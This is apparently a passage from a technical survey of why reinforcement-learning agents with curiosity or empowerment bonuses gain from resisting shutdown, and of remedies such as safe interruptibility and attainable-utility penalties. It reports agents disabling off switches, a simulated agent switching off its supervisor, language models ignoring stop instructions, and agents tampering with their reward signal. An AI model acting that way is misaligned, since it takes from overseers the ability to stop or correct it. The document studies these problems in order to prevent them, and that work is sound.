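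0.9 × 3 = 2.7 bits

Disabling the off switch raises the agent's bonus immediately. Taking control of the switch raises it further, to log₂ 9 (about 3.17 bits), because being off becomes a ninth outcome that the agent can choose.

Subtracting a constant from the bonus may not help either. An agent that is off can't affect anything, so its empowerment is zero by definition, unless the designer's model includes a restart. If the program treats being off as a lasting state and scores it like any other, it subtracts the constant there too, and the difference between on and off stays the same. With a bonus weight of β, an agent whose empowerment is 3 while on still loses 3β per step by being off.

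Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, regard this drive for self-preservation as useful. They argue that agents that can be permanently damaged and that maximise empowerment over long periods would learn to protect others, because cooperation gives everyone more options. They outline a way to study this but do not test it. The argument is weakest when the other party is a supervisor with an off switch, because the supervisor's power to use it reduces the agent's empowerment.

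### What trained agents have done

These calculations describe the best policy for a given reward, but a trained agent acts on what it has learned, which may not include anything about being stopped. Martin and colleagues prove that the ideal agent AIXI becomes increasingly confident that it will survive, whatever the true risk, because every step it remembers is one that it survived. It can still believe that actions it never takes would kill it.

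A simpler learner that starts by treating all survival rates as equally likely and then survives 1,000 steps will estimate about a 0.1% chance of being stopped at the next step, even if the true chance is much higher. An agent that trains over many episodes can learn about endings because the program records them.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines an argument that agents would avoid shutdown in situations unlike their training. According to this argument, training doesn't determine which reward the agent has learned for such situations, so the counting argument about power-seeking applies again, and under most of the possible rewards the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

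No published experiment seems to have given an agent both a novelty or empowerment bonus and a way to disable its shutdown. Curious agents have avoided death in games, and empowerment agents have fought off enemies in *Crafter*, but neither had an off switch to resist. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a suitable test, in which an agent can either reach a goal directly and risk an interruption or take a longer route to a button that disables the interruption. Researchers could add either bonus and measure how often the agent presses the button as the bonus weight rises.

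The closest result comes from *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which simulated an agent, the "child", that a supervisor, the "mother", interrupts with requests. The child earns one reward for its own activity and another for serving a request. It can also switch the mother off to avoid interruptions. The paper calculates that switching her off gives the child more reward when the reward for serving a request is less than 0.8165 times the reward for its own activity. When the child's own activity earned 6, serving a request therefore had to earn at least 4.9 to remove the incentive to switch her off. In every STOP condition, the child frequently switched the mother off in all five training runs. In the conditions that used correction, the rate was zero to two decimal places.

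The child had no curiosity or empowerment bonus, but a bonus for its own activity would be part of the same comparison. Raising the child's own reward from 5 to 6 raises the minimum reward for serving a request from 4.1 to 4.9.

Language models sometimes ignore instructions to stop, even without an engineered drive. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) told seven models to stop partway through their work. The models did not comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases across three settings. Some models gave unfinished work as the reason.

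### Learners that can be interrupted safely

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how to interrupt an agent repeatedly without teaching it to avoid interruptions. In its example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and the operator then has to shut the robot down and bring it in. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, it has more reason to stay indoors.

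Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's choice of action. The agent is safely interruptible if it eventually learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. This depends on how it updates its estimates:

- **Q-learning** updates its estimate using the best next action, even if the operator forces a different one. It is safely interruptible.
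- **Sarsa**, a similar algorithm, uses the next action that the agent actually takes. Its estimates therefore include the effect of interruptions, and it is not safely interruptible.
- **Safe-Sarsa**, their modified version, uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. It is safely interruptible.

In one example, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5, an agent can stay in one place for a reward of 0.9 per step, a discounted total of 1.8, or move between two places for 1 per step, a total of 2. If the operator interrupts it in the second place at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. An agent whose value estimates include the interruptions learns to stay put, so the operator never interrupts it again.

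*AI Safety Gridworlds* adds that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible either, although a simple change sometimes fixes this. PPO, which Burda and colleagues used to train their curious agents, is a policy-gradient method.

The proof for Q-learning requires exploration to continue indefinitely, because the estimates become correct only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. An operator who always interrupts the agent in some state prevents this, so Orseau and Armstrong let the agent ignore some interruptions. In one version, after n visits to a state, the agent explores with probability 1/√n and obeys an interruption with probability 1 − 1/√n. If the operator always interrupts there, the agent both ignores the interruption and explores with probability 1/n. These probabilities add up to infinity over all visits, as the proof requires. If both square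 roots were replaced by n, the probabilities would be 1/n² and add up to only about 1.6.

So the button sometimes fails. After 100 visits to a state, one press in ten there still has no effect. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an ideal agent in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. With natural logarithms, about 7% of presses still have no effect on that agent after a million steps.

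The theorem for Q-learning assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover a permanent shutdown. If the program records a shutdown as a final state worth 0, Q-learning learns to avoid it like any other bad outcome. The theorem also assumes that the reward for an observation is fixed, which is not true of a novelty bonus. If an operator keeps interrupting a robot when it goes outside, the robot sees less of the outside, so the bonus for going there stays larger and the interruptions can draw the robot back.

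### When curiosity works against survival

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that enough exploration is eventually fatal in a dangerous world. Their result covers asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up, in every environment a computer could simulate. It assumes that the true environment does not offer close to the maximum reward indefinitely.

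The proof starts with an agent that tries some course of action only a limited number of times. That agent would not be optimal in a possible environment that looks the same so far but gives the maximum reward forever after one more try. To be optimal there too, an agent has to try everything infinitely often. If one of those actions has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries and at most about a 5 in 100,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

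The agent can escape destruction only if it runs out of opportunities to be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a real-world agent that can no longer do anything dangerous has lost most of its abilities. To illustrate the problem, one of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

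The theorem applies directly to some curious agents. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Inq still explores often enough for the theorem to apply, even though its expected information gain shrinks over time. An agent like this would eventually try its own off switch, but it would also try disabling the switch, so the result does not mean that curiosity makes an agent easy to stop.

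An agent that does not aim for perfect performance can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that earns 0.5 each time it takes a familiar action. A second action either earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, or earns 0 for ever. After the second action fails at step 100, the chance that it will ever work is only 1 in 103. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, trying it again is worth at most 0.455 per step on average, which is less than 0.5, so the agent keeps to the familiar action.

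A proposed agent called Mentee lets a mentor choose its actions whenever it explores. It eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and hands over control less and less often. However, someone has to provide a mentor who won't do anything disastrous, and the agent isn't guaranteed to do better than that mentor.

### Penalising changes in power

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, discourage an agent from changing how well it could pursue other goals. The designer picks some extra reward functions, which can be random, and the agent learns Qᵢ, the value of each action for each of them. Its reward becomes:

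reward = R − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s,nothing)

Here R is the task reward, "nothing" means taking no action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that is off can't pursue any goal, so avoiding a shutdown greatly increases its abilities compared with doing nothing, and a penalty for losses alone wouldn't count that increase.

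Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grids. In one, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling an off switch within two steps, because otherwise the episode ended early. The best outcome was for the agent to leave the switch alone and fail the task.

| Agent | Leaves the switch alone | Grids passed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Compares with never having acted | Yes | 4 of 5 |
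| Penalises losses only | No | 4 of 5 |
| Learns without a model | No | 4 of 5 |
| Compares with the starting state | No | 3 of 5 |
| Penalises making states unreachable | No | 3 of 5 |
| No penalty | No | 2 of 5 |

The agent without a model failed because it compared its actions only one step ahead. Suppose an extra reward function gives 1 for every step the agent is on, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and doing nothing now and disabling it at the next step is worth 249, so the penalty is based on a difference of only 1. The full method uses a model to simulate nine steps, which is long enough for the agent to be shut down if it does nothing.

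The method therefore needs an accurate model, and it can make the agent too passive. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue the extra goals. With a task reward of 1, finishing is worth only 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that a single random reward function was enough in much larger game worlds, with a modest loss in task performance, but it tested side effects, not off switches. The method also works against an empowerment bonus, because it penalises the agent for gaining options while the bonus rewards it.

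### Minimising empowerment

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests subtracting empowerment from the reward so that an agent avoids positions of great influence. But empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control things, not how much its control matters. A button that cuts off a city's electricity adds at most 1 bit, while a panel that lights any one of 32 harmless lamps adds 5 bits.

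A penalty on empowerment can also make an agent seek shutdown. If the penalty is 0.01 per bit, an agent with 3 bits of empowerment loses 0.03 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of 3 at γ = 0.99. The agent can avoid this loss by switching itself off, and would do so unless the task was worth more than 3. It could also reduce the penalty by breaking its own tools.

Another option is to penalise only losses of empowerment. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes that this would miss some side effects. Such a penalty would also not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch, because doing so increases its empowerment.

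### Limiting the bonus

Capping the bonus per step does not remove the incentive to resist being stopped, since 0.01 per step still adds up to 1 over 100 steps. The designer has to limit the total. If an agent can earn at most 0.2 units of bonus over its lifetime, it can't lose more than 0.2 units by being stopped, and once it has earned them all, it loses none. But it then has no reason to explore, even if it hasn't found the task reward.

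A designer could instead give the bonus a setpoint, like hunger, so that the agent gains nothing from more novelty than it needs. The agent may then look for an easier way to meet the need. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies agents with several limited needs, including a need to explore, which they meet by seeing a part of the grid that is new in that episode. The agents can also use a tamper action, which gives them intrinsic reward but does nothing for the task. The paper treats this as wireheading, which means getting the reward signal without doing what the signal is meant to encourage.
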